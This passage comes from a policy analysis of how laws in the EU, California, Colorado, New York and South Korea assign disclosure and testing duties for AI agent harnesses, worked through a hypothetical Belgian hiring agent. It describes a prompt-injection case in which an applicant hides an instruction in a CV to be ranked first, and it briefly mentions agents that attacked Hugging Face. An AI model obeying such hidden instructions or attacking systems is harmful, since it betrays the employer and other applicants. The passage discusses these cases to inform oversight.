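| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of frontier models | A safety framework and reports of serious incidents | No |
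| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Technology that materially influences consequential decisions | Documentation from the technology's developer | No |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act (since January 2026) | Companies that develop AI or offer products that use it | Notices to users, and risk management for "high-impact" uses | No |

Gertler and colleagues' claim therefore also holds for these laws, including the RAISE Act, which they didn't survey. They caution that the Californian and Korean duties aren't equivalent and don't apply to every agent.

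SB 53 requires a report when a developer releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. On a plain reading, releasing a much more permissive harness for an unchanged model wouldn't require a new report. The law does cover some configurations that customers never see, because large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were an internal configuration of this kind. But the summary needn't describe the harness that produced the risk.

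Colorado's approach is closer to the EU's rules for high-risk systems. A law about consequential decisions has to cover the technology as people use it, so its documentation duty can apply to a vendor that bought its model from someone else. The law still wouldn't apply to a coding agent that leaks a password, because that involves no consequential decision about a person.

In California, the 2025 text of AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, which would not determine what each audit examines. SB 813, also from 2025, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Certifying an application could cover a model and harness together.

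The White House accord of September 2026 applies to companies. Audits under its voluntary pledge cover a particular configuration only if the company and its auditor choose to examine one.

### A hiring agent made from three parties' parts

Suppose a Belgian employer wants an agent to sort job applications. The employer pays a developer for access to a model, downloads a free open-source harness, and writes its own connectors to the applicant database and staff email. The agent scores each applicant and drafts the rejection letters.

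Scoring job applicants is on the EU's high-risk list. The employer put the system together for its own use, so it is both the provider and the deployer, even though it trained no model and wrote little of the harness. From December 2027 it would have to document and test the system, keep logs and arrange human oversight. It would also have to tell applicants that it uses the system.

The employer would assess its own hiring agent, and no outside body would have to check the work. According to Recital 43 of the European Union's amendments, only biometric systems among the listed uses currently need an outside assessor. Legal compliance therefore wouldn't give applicants the independent judgment that a certificate is supposed to provide.

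| Fact | Who holds it | Who is entitled to it under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The model's version, abilities and test results | Model developer | The AI Office on request; the employer in part, through the developer's documentation and their contract |
| The harness's code and default prompts | Harness maker and anyone who downloads them | Nobody in particular, though they are already public |
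| Weaknesses that the harness maker has found but not published | Harness maker | Nobody |
| Connectors, permissions and instructions | Employer | The regulator on request |
| The attack success rate of the assembled agent | Nobody until the employer tests it | The regulator on request, once a result exists |
| What the agent did with each application | Employer, with some records at the model developer | The regulator on request |

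The employer's legal position is strongest in relation to the model developer. According to the European Commission, suppliers of models, tools and services for a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. The employer could use that agreement to ask for notice of model updates, because the developer may otherwise change the model between two rounds of hiring without telling the employer.

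The harness maker owes the employer nothing under this provision, because the Act exempts anyone who makes tools or components publicly available under a free and open-source licence. The exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models, so even the developer of an open-weight model would need an agreement with the employer. It is hard to see how that would work for a model that thousands of companies download without contacting the developer, unless the licence itself can serve as the agreement.

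Suppose an applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the agent to rank that applicant first. The model developer may have tested the model against hidden instructions in its own harness, with good results. The harness maker may know that its software passes text from PDF files to the model without marking it as untrusted, but it has no duty to warn anyone. The employer knows that its connector opens PDF files, but may not know that this is dangerous. Each party knows part of the explanation, and only a test of the assembled agent would reliably show how the parts combine.

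If the agent does favour that applicant, finding the cause could be just as hard. Jenkins and colleagues point out that another company may control the logs that a human supervisor needs. Detailed logs also create a privacy problem, since they would contain CVs and perhaps interview notes. The experts at their workshop suggested giving each reader access only to the records they need.

Nobody has to publish the harness version, the permission settings or the attack success rate. The EU's public database of high-risk systems would show the system's name, its purpose and a short description of its inputs and operating logic. A rejected applicant could learn that AI played a part in the decision but not which configuration the employer ran.

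If the employer used the same model and harness to fix bugs instead, nearly all of these duties would no longer apply, because fixing bugs isn't a listed use. This would be true even if the connectors were just as dangerous.

### Six ways to make disclosure normal

Parliaments are only one possible source of a rule about harnesses. These are the main routes:

| Route | What it could achieve | Main weakness |
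|---|---|---|
| Statute | Reaches companies that would rather disclose nothing | Slow to write, and usually limited to certain uses or very large models |
| Technical standard | Defines the fields precisely, so that records are comparable | Voluntary unless a law or contract relies on it |
| Purchasing condition | Gives a buyer the record for the exact product on offer | Small buyers have little bargaining power, and the record may stay private |
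| Leaderboard rule | Makes the harness public along with every score | Covers configurations built for the benchmark, mostly for capability |
| Insurance | Rewards a vendor for describing its agent accurately | Depends on insurers covering the harm and checking the description |
| Liability | Makes missing records costly after an accident | Acts only after harm, and only if someone can sue |

Gertler and colleagues think that leaderboards and institutional buyers are the most likely to succeed. This is a judgment rather than a finding, since they don't measure how often either has changed what companies disclose. It is plausible because both can act without first settling the legal meaning of "substantial modification". A leaderboard can reject an entry the day after it adopts a rule, and a hospital group or government department can refuse to sign a contract.

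Leaderboards and buyers would require different records. A leaderboard operator needs to know the harness, tools and budget behind a score, but has little reason to ask whether customers can switch off an approval step. A buyer cares about that step and may not care about the leaderboard configuration. If each large buyer wrote its own questionnaire, vendors would answer the same questions in dozens of formats. A common technical standard that buyers could refer to would solve this problem.

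The EU gives companies a strong reason to follow its official standards, because a high-risk system that meets them is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover. But the EU cites late standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, by 16 months for the listed uses. Any proposal that depends on a standard for harness records could therefore be delayed for a long time.

Assessors will also need the right skills. The 2026 amendments created codes for the kinds of AI that an assessment body is competent to assess. One code covers emerging technologies "including Agentic AI", but only those that no other code covers. Another covers generative systems built on general-purpose models, and most of the agents described in earlier sections could fit either. The codes reflect that agents may need special expertise, but they set no test for agents.

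Insurance can supplement these routes, as the AIUC-1 scheme is meant to, but its effect depends on what insurers agree to cover. Liability may become more important in Europe. Jenkins and colleagues note that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes clear that software, including AI, can count as a product under no-fault liability, which means an injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive also lets courts order a company to hand over evidence and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. A vendor that can't show which configuration was running would be in a weak position.

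The directive covers harms such as injury, damaged property and destroyed data. It wouldn't help an applicant who missed out on a job because of a manipulated ranking. That person would have to rely on other law, such as the rules against discrimination.

The most realistic path is probably for leaderboards and large buyers to start asking for a harness record now, and for a standards body to decide later which fields it should contain. Legislators could then require the record where the consequences are serious, and by then they would have much better evidence of what it costs. High-risk uses in the EU are the natural place to begin, since providers there will have to write down most of this information anyway.

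### The case for keeping duties on a few model developers

The strongest argument against any of this is that a regulator can supervise a handful of model developers but not everyone who connects a tool. Suppose 10 developers supply models to 20,000 companies, and the regulator carries out 500 inspections a year. Inspecting each developer monthly would take 120 of them. With the remaining 380, the regulator would need more than 50 years to inspect each of the other companies once. A rule that inspectors can't enforce may burden honest companies without affecting the others.

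Cost supports the same conclusion. The European Union found that complying with the AI Act was a heavier burden than expected. Under its amendments, small and medium-sized companies, which make up most EU companies, are to get a simplified form for technical documentation. A model developer can spread the cost of a difficult test over millions of users, whereas the Belgian employer would pay for tests that benefit only its own applicants. To avoid that cost, small firms might buy a complete agent from one of the largest developers, which would leave the market with fewer harnesses and less competition.

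These are good reasons to make the model developer responsible for capability tests and severe misuse risks, since only the developer can test the model without its filters. They are much weaker reasons to make it responsible for how an unfamiliar agent handles a connected database, because the developer doesn't know what the employer connected or which approvals the employer switched off, and inspecting the developer wouldn't reveal either.

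Another flaw in the cost argument is that keeping a record is much cheaper than running a full safety test. Harness software can generate most of a configuration record automatically, and the harness maker has to write that feature only once for all its users. To limit the cost of full tests, the law could require them only for high-risk uses and let companies with the same configuration share the results.

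Concentrating duties works best when the developer also makes the harness. With Claude Code or Codex, one company controls the model, the default permissions and the updates, and can test them together before release. The EU's decision to give the AI Office sole supervision of most such pairs suits this arrangement. For the employer's agent, the model developer can supply test results and the harness maker a tool that records the settings, but only the employer can check what the assembled agent does with real applications.
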